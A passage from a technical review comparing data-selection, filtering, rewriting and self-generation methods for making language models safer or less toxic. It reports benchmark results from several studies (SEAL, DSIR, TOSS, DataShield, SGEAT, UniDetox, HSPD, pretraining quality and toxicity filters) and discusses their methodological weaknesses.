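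DSIR does better than random selection in three of the six columns and worse in the other three, while SEAL does better in five. Adding a few examples of safe answers to harmful requests, without any selection, does better than DSIR on HEx-PHI for every model.

DSIR's target was a poor match for the goal. The "safe" set was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca, an ordinary instruction dataset, so DSIR selected examples that resembled SlimOrca rather than safe answers to harmful requests. This fits the Llama-3 results, where DSIR came first on only one of the three tests, ordinary SlimOrca questions, with a win rate of 55.8 against 53.9 for SEAL and 50.8 for random selection.

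The setup was still favourable to DSIR. Unsafe examples made up a fifth of the pool and came from a different source, so a method could have discarded all of them by telling the two sources apart. Perfect weights would be about 1.24 for ordinary examples and zero for unsafe ones. Toxic documents made up only about 2% of the pool for GPT-2, where DSIR did slightly worse than random selection.

A win rate is also an indirect measure of harmful compliance. In an example from Shen and colleagues, both models refuse to help hack a company's database, but one adds that tutorials are available online, and the plainer refusal wins. A model can therefore improve its win rate without refusing more requests.

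Part of the benefit came from training on less data. On Merlinite, keeping a random 20% raised the average win rate on the two safety tests by 15.2 points. SEAL at the same size raised it by 14.2 or 14.5, depending on which small model learned the weights. SEAL did better when the methods kept 80%, with gains of 15.7 or 19.1 points against 5.0 for random selection. SEAL took 27 to 33 hours of computing at that size, while training on the random 20% took three hours and lost about 2 to 3 points on ordinary questions.

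Li and colleagues reran DSIR and SEAL on the same mixed data, with GPT-4o as the judge. On Llama-3, DSIR scored higher on HH (67.4 against 58.2) and SEAL scored higher on HEx-PHI (68.8 against 60.8). On Llama-2, DSIR scored higher on both. The ranking of the two methods evidently varies across models and benchmarks. Their random baseline drops single tokens instead of whole examples, so it is not a fair comparison for either method.

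Their own method, TOSS, did far better, with 88.8 on HH and 87.5 on HEx-PHI for Llama-3. It trains one model on harmful answers and another on useful ones, and scores each token $y$ of an answer by

$$S(y)=\log p_{\text{harmful}}(y\mid\text{context})-\log p_{\text{useful}}(y\mid\text{context})$$

Training then excludes the 10% of tokens with the highest scores. Like DSIR's weight, this score is based on two probabilities, but it compares useful text with harmful text rather than with the whole pool. The test favoured TOSS in one respect, because TOSS could remove the worst tokens from every unsafe example. DSIR and SEAL had to discard whole examples, and discarding 10% of them left at least half of the unsafe ones in place.

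### Fine-tuning data with nothing harmful in it

Shen and colleagues found that selection made little difference when every example in the pool was benign. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on 90% of 49,900 ordinary examples, with a similar set as the target. On HEx-PHI, the win rates were 53.5 for random selection, 52.6 for SEAL and 51.4 for DSIR. On HH, they were 50.2, 52.0 and 48.6, respectively. DSIR scored below random selection on both, though by margins small enough to be chance.

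Wu and colleagues measured harmful compliance directly and found much larger effects with newer models. The next table gives the percentage of HEx-PHI requests each model complied with after fine-tuning on Alpaca, as judged by GPT-4o. Every filter removed 20% of the examples.

| Training data | Phi-3-medium | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 62.0 | 32.1 | 44.1 | 24.2 |
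| Random selection | 59.1 | 29.5 | 41.8 | 22.1 |
| SEAL | 34.2 | 19.8 | 32.4 | 15.6 |
| DataShield | 17.2 | 11.4 | 16.1 | 8.8 |

DataShield feeds safe and unsafe answers to harmful requests into three other chat models and records their internal activations. It then finds the main directions in which the activations vary for each kind of answer, and removes the training examples whose activations lie closer to the unsafe directions than to the safe ones. On about 14,000 examples from Dolly, another ordinary instruction dataset, this took 64 minutes, compared with 835 for SEAL.

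Random removal barely helped here, so the gains depended on which examples the filters removed. It is unclear why SEAL did so much better than in Shen and colleagues' own benign test. The models, the data and the amount removed all differed, and a win rate may not capture changes that are visible in a compliance rate. Wu and colleagues did not test DSIR, but their results show that ordinary instruction data contains examples worth removing that a search for rude or openly dangerous text would miss.

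### Finding unsafe examples directly

A model's behaviour after training only indirectly shows how well a selection method works. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether methods can find unsafe examples. They hid 66 to 97 of them among 10,000 ordinary conversations and had each method rank the whole set, using 10 to 30 other unsafe examples as a reference. They call the task toxicity and bias filtering, but many of the unsafe examples are calm, helpful answers to harmful requests, such as an explanation of how to persuade people that the Rwandan genocide never happened.

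Five of the twelve methods tested, including LESS, are attribution methods, which estimate how much each training example influenced a model's output. The others are simpler baselines and safety classifiers. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every other example. A random ranking would score less than 0.01. The figures are averages over three sets of unsafe examples. The first three methods use Llama-3.1-8B.

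| Method | Ordinary conversations only | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Plain gradient similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Similarity of internal activations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.269 | 0.253 |

Comparing activations needs no gradients, yet it identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly in the first test. On two models with about a billion parameters, it performed about the same as LESS.

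The second test adds 66 to 121 harmful requests that were properly refused. Developers often include such examples to keep a model safe, so removing them would be counterproductive. Attribution methods and activation similarity wrongly flagged many of them as unsafe, while the two leading safety classifiers were hardly affected. A refusal and a harmful answer can share the same request and much of the same style. DSIR was not tested, but its word counts would have the same problem.

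The reference examples matter as much as the method. When Jiao and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's own answers as reference examples instead of labelled unsafe answers, LESS's score on one set fell from 1.000 to 0.002.

Good detection didn't reliably produce a safer model, either. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that each method ranked as most unsafe and trained Llama-3.1-8B again. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the model's answers received the worst grade 60.0% of the time with all the unsafe examples in its training data and 56.0% with none. Removing LESS's top 30 brought the figure to 55.3%. Removing the top 30 by activation similarity raised it to 74.0%, even though that method's ranking on this set was nearly perfect (0.980), so almost all the examples it removed must have been unsafe. The most likely explanation is that results vary more from one training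 run to the next than they do from removing 30 examples.

### Medical advice and the missing count

A related problem in medical fine-tuning is that a model can learn to give patients unsafe advice. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from HealthCareMagic, a dataset of about 100,000 online exchanges between patients and doctors. GPT-5.6 Sol graded only 28% of the doctors' answers as relatively safe. In one of the unsafe answers, a doctor reassured the parent of a sick child whose temperature had fallen to 93.8°F (34.3°C).

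Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite 45,000 answers. Clinicians checked 25,000 of these, which became the safe set. The candidate pool held the other 20,000 plus 5,000 original answers from the two most harmful grades. Each method kept 80% of the pool. They then measured how often the models answered 466 patient questions safely and how good the models' medical answers were on HealthBench, a separate test.

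| Training data | Safe answers, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe answers, Qwen3-8B | Health score, Llama-3.1-8B | Health score, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 57.3% | 79.8% | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Random selection | 62.9% | 81.8% | 14.6 | 31.2 |
| DSIR | 62.7% | 81.3% | 17.0 | 32.4 |
| LESS | 63.1% | 82.0% | 16.5 | 31.3 |
| SEAL | 64.7% | 82.6% | 18.9 | 31.3 |
| S-BDS | 69.3% | 85.6% | 19.0 | 31.8 |

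S-BDS is Shi and colleagues' modification of SEAL. They noticed that SEAL tends to put most of its weight on a few examples. On Shen and colleagues' mixed data, 5% of the examples received 42% of the total. The rest had weights close to zero, which makes their order unreliable, and a rule that keeps the top 80% depends on that order. If $p_i$ is example $i$'s share of the total weight, S-BDS adds the penalty

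$$\lambda\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

which is lowest when all the weights are equal. With $\lambda=1$, the top 5% received 13% of the weight.

DSIR, LESS and random selection performed about equally on Llama. Across 466 questions, the DSIR model gave one fewer safe answer than the model trained on randomly selected data, and the LESS model gave one more. S-BDS's lead over SEAL is larger, about 22 answers on Llama and 14 on Qwen, but it comes from a single random seed. GPT-4 graded the answers, and clinicians who reviewed a sample of 480 disagreed with its labels 11% of the time.

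Shi and colleagues state that they evaluated the risk composition of the selected subsets, but they do not report the most useful figure, the share of the 5,000 risky examples that each method kept. Each method discarded exactly 5,000 examples, so a perfect selector would have kept none of the risky ones. Random selection must have kept about 80% of them, which left its subset about as risky as the whole pool. It still gained 5.6 points on Llama, almost half of S-BDS's 12. As on Merlinite, a shorter training run seems to have preserved some safety by itself, although chance may have helped.

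The missing shares matter most for DSIR. GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten the answers in the safe set and in four fifths of the pool, using the same instructions for both. The risky answers came directly from a web forum, with its stock greetings and garbled spelling, so word counts should easily separate them from the rewritten ones. Either DSIR failed to separate them, or it discarded many of the risky examples and the model became no safer. DSIR's health scores were higher than random selection's on both models, which suggests that its selection differed from a random one and slightly favours the second explanation.

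Shi and colleagues also varied the proportions of safety data (the clinician-checked answers plus S-BDS's selection) and data from 50,000 unscreened exchanges, keeping the number of training steps the same. Llama's share of safe answers rose from 38.0% with only unscreened data to 74.7% with only safety data. Its health score was highest, at 21.3, with an equal mix. The 37-point rise in safe answers is three times the gain from S-BDS's selection. Most of the safety data consisted of answers that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten.

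## Training on generated or rewritten text instead of selected text

Developers can have a model rewrite toxic web text, much as Shi and colleagues did with doctors' answers. They can also have it write clean documents from scratch instead of searching a large pool for them.

### A model that writes its own training text

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, call their method SGEAT (Self-Generation Enabled domain-Adaptive Training). Its most effective version has four steps:

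1. The model writes 100,000 documents without a prompt. The researchers score them with Perspective, cut the least toxic 25,000 in half and use the first halves as prompts.
2. The model writes four continuations of each prompt, each up to 1,000 tokens long, which gives another 100,000 documents.
3. The researchers score these too and keep the least toxic half.
4. They train the model on the remaining 50,000 documents for three passes, exactly as in DAPT.

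The filter can be lenient because only 0.44% of the generated text scores as toxic, compared with 4% of OpenWebText in the same measurement. DAPT used about 150,000 documents, the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText, as in the original GPT-2 experiment.

The next table gives results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Accuracy is an average over nine language tasks.

| Method | Toxicity probability, all prompts | Same, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity | Accuracy |
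|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 59% | 90% | 51% | 10.18 | 54.3 |
| Non-toxic Jigsaw comments | 61% | 90% | 53% | 11.51 | 54.6 |
| DAPT | 43% | 79% | 33% | 10.40 | 54.7 |
| SGEAT | 37% | 77% | 26% | 11.19 | 54.4 |
| DExperts | 18% | 47% | 11% | 19.87 | 46.2 |

SGEAT lowered toxicity probability by 6 points more than DAPT with a third as many documents, though most of that difference comes from non-toxic prompts. It also raised perplexity by 1.0, compared with 0.2 for DAPT. An equal mixture of the two datasets gave results between the two on both measures, so a developer can mix them to balance lower toxicity against lower perplexity.

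Wang and colleagues attribute the result to how closely the generated text matches what the model already tends to write. The unchanged model's perplexity is 5.98 on the SGEAT text and 7.93 on OpenWebText. Training on generated text changes the probabilities of passages the model might produce, whereas much of a web document is text it would rarely write. The match doesn't have to be exact. When they trained a 126-million-parameter model on documents written by the 1.3-billion-parameter one, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.56 to 0.41, close to the 0.39 it reached with its own documents.

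### Why comments labelled non-toxic did not help

The Jigsaw comments in the table come from a public dataset of online comments that human annotators labelled for toxicity. Wang and colleagues used only the about 144,000 comments labelled non-toxic, and the model became slightly more toxic.

A non-toxic label means only that a comment fell on the acceptable side of a cutoff. These comments had an average Perspective score of 0.17, compared with 0.01 for the DAPT documents and 0.03 for the SGEAT documents. Text the model generated without a prompt averaged 0.12. Training on the comments therefore pulled the model towards text that was, on average, slightly more toxic than what it already wrote.

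Low toxicity in the training text isn't enough either. Wang and colleagues generated all the documents from the single prompt that gave the least toxic output. The text had an average toxicity score of about 0.0004, far below the DAPT documents, but the trained model's toxicity probability fell only to 52%. A model learns little about other subjects from documents that all continue one harmless opening.

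The wording of a prompt can matter more than the toxicity score of the text it produces, so checking only the score can miss a harmful dataset. Wang and colleagues generated one dataset with a prompt saying that the text would be kind and respectful, and another with a prompt saying that it would *not* contain rude language. After filtering, both datasets had an average toxicity score of 0.07, but training on the first lowered the model's toxicity probability to 43%, while training on the second raised it to 62%.

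### From 126 million to 530 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues ran both methods on five models that had learned from the same pretraining corpus.

| Parameters | Toxicity probability, unchanged | After DAPT | After SGEAT | Perplexity, unchanged | After DAPT | After SGEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% | 17.76 | 17.97 | 19.55 |
| 357 million | 58% | 43% | 36% | 13.18 | 13.33 | 14.39 |
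| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% | 10.18 | 10.40 | 11.19 |
| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% | 7.86 | 8.12 | 8.91 |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% | 6.27 | 7.32 | 7.86 |

Before detoxification, the five models were almost equally toxic, which suggests that toxicity depends much more on the training text than on model size. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to detoxify. From the smallest model to the largest, the reduction in toxicity shrinks from 20 points to 10 with DAPT, and from 27 to 16 with SGEAT.

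SGEAT's toxicity reduction changes mostly at the smallest and largest model sizes. Between 357 million and 8.3 billion parameters, it is nearly constant at 21 or 22 points. The largest model trained at half the learning rate of the others, which may help explain why its toxicity fell less. That can't be the whole explanation, because training still changed the model a good deal. DAPT raised its perplexity by 17%, compared with 3% for the 8.3-billion-parameter model.

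Training on more text appears to work better than repeating the same text. With 100,000 SGEAT documents instead of 50,000, the largest model's toxicity probability fell to 41%, and perplexity rose only from 7.86 to 7.92. Five passes over the smaller set lowered toxicity probability further, to 39%, but perplexity rose to 9.63 and accuracy dropped from 62.6 to 58.8.

The largest model did better when training changed only an adapter, a small set of new layers inserted into the model, and left the original parameters fixed. With SGEAT, an adapter brought the 530-billion-parameter model to 41%, with a perplexity of 7.22 and an accuracy of 63.3, all better than when the whole model was trained. At 1.3 billion parameters, adapters had no clear advantage.

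### DExperts and the human raters

DExperts, a method from Liu and colleagues' paper of the same name, cuts toxicity much further. It adjusts each word choice without changing the model's parameters, using two helper models, one trained on non-toxic text and the other on toxic text. It raises the probability of words that are likelier under the non-toxic model than under the toxic one, and lowers it for words where the reverse is true. Wang and colleagues used their DAPT model as the non-toxic helper.

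DExperts made generation three times slower, nearly doubled perplexity and lowered accuracy from 54.3 to 46.2. With DExperts, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had worse perplexity and accuracy than the unchanged 126-million-parameter model.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler way of reducing toxicity during generation. It generates up to four continuations and returns the first that Perspective scores as non-toxic, or the least toxic if all four fail. Combined with SGEAT, this gave a toxicity probability of 21%, close to the 18% of DExperts, with no further loss of accuracy or increase in perplexity. But Perspective is used both to choose the continuations and to measure their toxicity, so people might see a smaller improvement.

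As an independent check, Wang and colleagues had 187 crowd workers rate continuations of 300 prompts. For each prompt, the workers saw only the continuation that Perspective had scored as the most toxic of 25. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the workers' average toxicity score fell from 0.44 to 0.38 after DAPT, 0.36 after SGEAT and 0.28 with DExperts. Perspective's average fell from 0.57 to 0.47, 0.43 and 0.31. The two averages correlated at 0.97 across 19 models, so Perspective's scores ranked the methods much as people did, but they overstated the drop in toxicity. For the largest model, DAPT lowered the workers' average only from 0.42 to 0.40.

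Perspective was less reliable on individual texts. When SGEAT was combined with DExperts, 34% of the texts that Perspective marked as toxic were harmless according to most raters. The document with the highest toxicity score in the pretraining corpus, 0.993, was an advertisement for a house-cleaning company.

### UniDetox and its 640 texts

SGEAT still needs a toxicity scorer to pick its documents. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, build the preference for clean text into the writing itself. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version, on 25,150 examples of hate speech. They then sampled new text according to how much more probable the original model found it than the toxic copy did:

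$$s(x)=\log p_{\text{base}}(x)-\log p_{\text{toxic}}(x)$$

To keep the text readable, they allowed only words with at least a tenth of the probability of the original model's first choice.

The score resembles the one that TOSS uses on single tokens, with the sign reversed. It also has a useful link to training. If $\theta$ stands for a model's parameters, then for small differences between the two models

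$$s(x)\approx(\theta_{\text{base}}-\theta_{\text{toxic}})\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The last factor is the direction that training on $x$ moves the parameters, so training on high-scoring text moves a model away from the toxic copy.

The dataset has 640 texts of at most 256 tokens each, or under 164,000 tokens in total, compared with 63 million in the original DAPT set. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL and three larger open models (OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and Llama-2-7B) on these texts. As a baseline, they trained each model on ordinary samples from GPT-2 XL.

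They tested the models on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about social groups, many of which express prejudice without rude words. The next table gives toxicity probabilities, measured with Perspective, for the kinds of prejudice that the hate speech data covered.

| Model | Unchanged | Ordinary GPT-2 XL samples | UniDetox, same learning rate | UniDetox, learning rate five times higher |
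|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

Training on unfiltered samples from GPT-2 XL made three of the four models less toxic. Wang and colleagues did not test unfiltered documents, so some of SGEAT's benefit may likewise come from training on generated text of any kind.

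UniDetox's best results use the higher learning rate, for which there is no baseline. At the baseline's learning rate, UniDetox's advantage is 6 to 13 points when toxicity is scored with Perspective. With Detoxify, which Lu and colleagues used for their main results, the advantage on Llama-2-7B is only 2 points (0.55 against 0.57). The contrast with the toxic copy helps, but much of the large reduction in toxicity may come from the higher learning rate.

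At the higher learning rate, that training took each model through the 640 texts about 38 times. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 41.7% to 36.3%, and the variety of word pairs in its output fell by more than 40%. The perplexity of its output, measured by the unchanged model, improved from 8.56 to 7.70, but this is weak evidence of better quality because less varied text is easier to predict.

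On Falcon-7B, a version of DExperts that used only the toxic helper did better than UniDetox under both scorers, although Lu and colleagues describe UniDetox as the best method on every model. But the perplexity of the DExperts text was 28.7, against 7.9 for UniDetox. On the chat version of Llama-2-7B, UniDetox at the lower learning rate increased toxicity probability under Detoxify from 0.39 to 0.44. Training on text sampled from a 2019 model may have weakened the chat model's own safety training.

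The 640 texts have an average Detoxify toxicity score of 0.003, and the ordinary samples average 0.008. Both scores are so low that selecting the least toxic text would barely distinguish the two sets. They still affected the models differently, so here too the effect of training on a text depends on more than its toxicity score.

### Rewriting 4chan conversations

Rewriting starts from a real document and tries to keep its information, whereas a model that writes freely can draw only on what it has already learned. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) tested rewriting on text from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for racist and sexist posts. Other researchers have used the board's text unaltered, but this study took a message and a reply from each of 100,000 threads and asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to remove the toxic content and keep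 the rest.

Rewriting lowered the threads' average Perspective score from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 of conversations that Gemini generated from scratch. A score of 0.13 is still much higher than the averages of the DAPT and SGEAT datasets, and not far below the 0.17 of the Jigsaw comments that failed to help. Jiang and colleagues measured the toxicity of the rewritten threads, but not of a model trained on them.

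They did test how much information survived. While rewriting each exchange, Gemini also turned any facts in it into quiz questions. A smaller Gemini model fine-tuned on the rewritten threads correctly answered 92% of 5,000 questions, more than it had before the fine-tuning. The model that rewrote the text also chose the facts, so the quiz would miss anything it had overlooked in both tasks. The quiz also does not test whether the claims from 4chan are true.

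The rewritten threads were about as varied as the originals and much more varied than the invented conversations, which shared about three times as many word pairs with one another. Fine-tuning also made the model sound more like a forum user. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to identify 31% of the fine-tuned model's replies as machine-written, up from 4% before.

### Rewriting hate speech with HSPD

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrite toxic text with a pipeline called HSPD (Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification) and then measure the models trained on it. A prompt asks Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to rewrite a toxic text without changing its meaning. A still smaller model, fine-tuned on hate speech, reads along. At each word, the program measures the distance $\delta$ between the two models' predictions and converts it into a strength:

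$$\alpha=\frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}$$

A distance of 0.1 gives a strength of 0.09, and a distance of 1 gives 0.41. The strength determines how many of the toxic model's favoured words the program suppresses, and by how much. The program therefore changes little when the models' predictions are similar.

The program produces 18 versions of each text, three at each of six levels of randomness. It scores version $y$ of text $a$ by

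$$\tfrac12\,(1-\text{toxicity}(y))+\tfrac12\,\text{similarity}(a,y)$$

and keeps the best one. Similarity comes from comparing embeddings, and toxicity comes from Detoxify.

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned six models on 640 rewritten texts. They removed toxicity towards groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and used disability as the unseen category. The table gives toxicity probabilities on ToxiGen, as measured by Detoxify.

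| Model | Unchanged, covered | UniDetox, covered | HSPD, covered | Unchanged, unseen | UniDetox, unseen | HSPD, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
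| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement on GPT-2 XL from 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is UniDetox's score. The unchanged model scored 0.54, so the full reduction is larger. HSPD did best in every comparison except the unseen category on OPT-6.7B, where UniDetox was ahead by a point. The unseen category comes from the same test collection as the others, so the results show that the effect carries over to a new target of prejudice, but don't show whether it carries over to a different kind of writing.

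The low scores are partly due to the set-up, because Detoxify both helps choose the training texts and grades the model. DAPT has the same circularity with Perspective. Shao and colleagues also did not compare HSPD with training on 640 selected clean texts or 640 ordinary ones. Still, HSPD plausibly has one advantage over DAPT, because the cleanest web pages contain few passages about contentious subjects, while rewritten hate speech includes civil sentences about the groups that the test prompts mention.

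It is less clear which part of the pipeline reduces toxicity. On GPT-2 XL, training on texts rewritten with the prompt alone lowered toxicity probability in the covered categories only to 0.48, and adding the toxic model lowered it to 0.26. On Llama-2-7B, the prompt alone lowered it to 0.25, and an older, simpler way of contrasting the two models lowered it to 0.15, slightly better than HSPD.

HSPD made the models' writing less fluent and less varied. The perplexity of Llama-2-7B's output rose from 7.5 to 18.4, and the variety of its word pairs fell by about half. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 1 to 4 points across the six models.

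### What each method costs and keeps

SGEAT scores about 200,000 documents, compared with several million for lowest-toxicity selection, but the model must also generate up to 200 million tokens. UniDetox took about 4.4 hours on one A100 graphics processor for all four models, while training the toxic helper models for DExperts took 23.5 hours. DSIR needs no generation and selected from a far larger pool in 4.5 hours on ordinary processors.

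Rewriting a whole pretraining corpus takes much more computation. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating it, so Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting could use up to a third as much as a full training run. Later runs can reuse the rewritten text without repeating this work. In their tests on removing personal information, a small fine-tuned model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a small model may be enough for rewriting toxic text too.

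HSPD's 18 versions multiply the computation needed. By the same rough arithmetic, using HSPD on an entire corpus would take about three times as much computation as training a 7-billion-parameter model on that corpus. Rewriting only the toxic documents, about 2% of OpenWebText by Gehman and colleagues' count, would reduce this to about 6% of the computation used for training.

Rewriting lets a developer keep the useful parts of a document that selection would discard because of a few insults. But it tends to flatten slang and humour, whereas selection keeps the original wording of whatever it accepts. Shao and colleagues warn that HSPD can weaken sarcasm and emotional force.

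Preserving a text's meaning is also risky when that meaning is harmful. In one rewritten text that Shao and colleagues present as a success, a bookseller still describes feeling uneasy whenever a black man enters the shop. The rewrite removes the slurs but keeps the prejudice in polite language, which a toxicity scorer can easily miss. Lowest-toxicity selection might miss such a passage too, but it would probably have discarded the original.

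## Quality and toxicity filters applied before pretraining

Most of the methods so far correct a model that has already learned from the web. Developers also filter web text before pretraining, most commonly for quality rather than low toxicity. High quality usually means resemblance to Wikipedia and books, which Xie and colleagues also used as the target for DSIR when they trained general models from scratch. If such text were also less toxic, developers who selected for quality would get some detoxification without extra work.

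Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, provide the best evidence on this question. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on different versions of C4 and *The Pile*. Their quality filter, the classifier that Google used for PaLM and GLaM, is similar to DSIR. It scores a document by how much its words, regardless of order, resemble those of Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The main difference is that Longpre and colleagues applied a fixed cut-off, whereas DSIR uses a weighted random draw.

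### Filtering from both ends

The quality score runs from 0 (high quality) to 1 (low quality). In separate runs, Longpre and colleagues removed documents scoring above 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 or 0.7. For toxicity, they used Perspective scores with cut-offs of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. They also tried inverse filters, which remove the highest-quality or least toxic text, and a word-list filter, which removes any document containing a listed obscenity. Every model trained for the same number of steps, about 185 billion tokens, so the remaining text was repeated more often under a strict filter.

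They measured toxic generation with RealToxicityPrompts. To measure toxicity detection, they fine-tuned each model on collections of labelled offensive text and tested how well it told toxic examples from harmless ones. They also tested question answering on 27 datasets. The table gives the results for C4. Its last two columns show the percentage change from a model trained on unfiltered text.

| Text removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
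|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | – | – |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 40.3% | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3% | 34.8% | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2% | 30.0% | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0% | 19.8% | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Documents with listed words | 78.6% | 74.7% | 31.8% | −1.8 | – |
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92.2% | 87.8% | 49.6% | +1.4 | +1.6 |
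| Quality score above 0.975 | 90.6% | 85.4% | 46.0% | −0.1 | +2.7 |
| Quality score above 0.95 | 83.9% | 86.3% | 44.0% | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Quality score above 0.9 | 73.3% | 85.2% | 44.8% | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Quality score above 0.7 | 45.6% | 86.5% | 44.7% | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| Highest quality (below 0.5) | 73.3% | 86.3% | 44.3% | −0.9 | −3.3 |

Quality filtering did not make the models less toxic. The clearest comparison is between the quality cut-off of 0.9 and the toxicity cut-off of 0.5, because they removed almost the same amount of text. On non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability rose by 3 points with the quality filter and fell by 12 with the toxicity filter. Question answering performance rose by 1.4% with the quality filter and fell by 2.1% with the toxicity filter. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the toxicity filter may hurt question answering simply by leaving less text to learn from.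 But the quality filter removed slightly more text and still improved question answering, so the amount of text alone can't explain the loss.

### What toxicity filtering achieved and cost

Stricter toxicity filters worked better. Removing only documents that scored above 0.95 had no measurable effect on toxic generation, while removing those above 0.3 more than halved toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts. If all prompts of one kind carried the same risk, this strictest filter cut the risk that any one continuation was toxic by 59% on non-toxic prompts and 56% on toxic ones. The same rough calculation gave about 60% and 57% for DAPT on the small GPT-2. The models, the sampling rules and probably the versions of Perspective differ, so the match is partly luck. Still, the strictest filter, which removed two fifths of the pretraining text, seems to have reduced toxicity no more than a short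 round of extra training on very clean documents.

Perspective was used both to select the training text and to score the models, but this can't explain the whole reduction in toxicity. The word-list filter doesn't use Perspective, and it still lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts by 10 points.

The filters reduced toxicity less on *The Pile*. The cut-off of 0.3 lowered toxicity probability on toxic prompts only from 88.9% to 78.5%. The word list lowered it slightly further, to 76.1%, while keeping more of the text. *The Pile* contains whole books, and a word list catches a single obscenity anywhere in a long document, which a score for the whole document may miss.

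The loss in toxicity detection came mostly from DynaHate, a set of hateful and harmless messages that people wrote to fool classifiers. With the cut-off of 0.3, the score on its hardest round fell from 84.2 to 75.6 (guessing would score 50). On Social Bias Frames, a collection of offensive posts, it fell only from 91.2 to 89.4. A model trained on little abuse apparently still recognises the obvious kind but has more trouble with disguised hostility. This matters for content moderation, and Longpre and colleagues conclude that pretraining should aim at recognising toxicity and leave suppressing toxic output to later stages. Other researchers have since deliberately added toxic text to pretraining data.

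The inverse toxicity filter removed documents with toxicity scores below 0.06. Every document that Gehman and colleagues used for DAPT was below this threshold, scoring 0.032 or less. Training on C4 without its least toxic 8% produced a model that was more toxic but 1.6% better at answering questions. The least toxic web text may therefore be less informative than average, which would be another reason to mix other text into DAPT.

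### How far to trust the rise in toxicity

Longpre and colleagues report that quality filtering raised toxic generation by 7 to 11%. They also write, in the caption to their detailed results, that it made models worse at detecting toxicity, but their figures show an improvement at three of the four cut-offs. The rise in toxic generation is less certain than the percentages suggest, because they are averages over three measures and much of the increase comes from one of them, a set of template prompts about gender, race and religion. At the quality cut-off of 0.9, the share of toxic replies to these prompts rose from 3.4% to 4.3%, with margins of error of 0.6 and 0.7 points. In the toxicity experiments, the share for unfiltered C4 is 3.9%. With the baseline figures from those experiments, the average increase would be about 6% instead of 11%.

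Removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%. If resemblance to Wikipedia and books made models more toxic, this filter should have reduced toxicity. Each setting had only one training run, so a cautious reading is that selecting for quality left toxicity about the same, or perhaps slightly higher. Selecting for quality did not reduce toxicity at any cut-off.

### Wikipedia is clean, but books are not

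The text in C4 may explain this. Documents rated high in quality were on average 1.1 times as toxic as the whole corpus, and those rated low in quality were 0.9 times as toxic. Documents rated highly toxic also had higher quality scores than average.

High-quality text in *The Pile* can be low or high in toxicity, depending on its source. Wikipedia articles had three times the average quality score and 0.6 times the average toxicity. Books had almost twice the average quality score but 3.5 times the average toxicity, and more than four times the average profanity and sexual content. Novels are carefully edited but often contain quarrels, threats and sex. DSIR's usual target combines Wikipedia and books, so one half favors less toxic text and the other favors more toxic text. The toxicity of books is also consistent with the high toxicity of GPT-1, which was trained on them.

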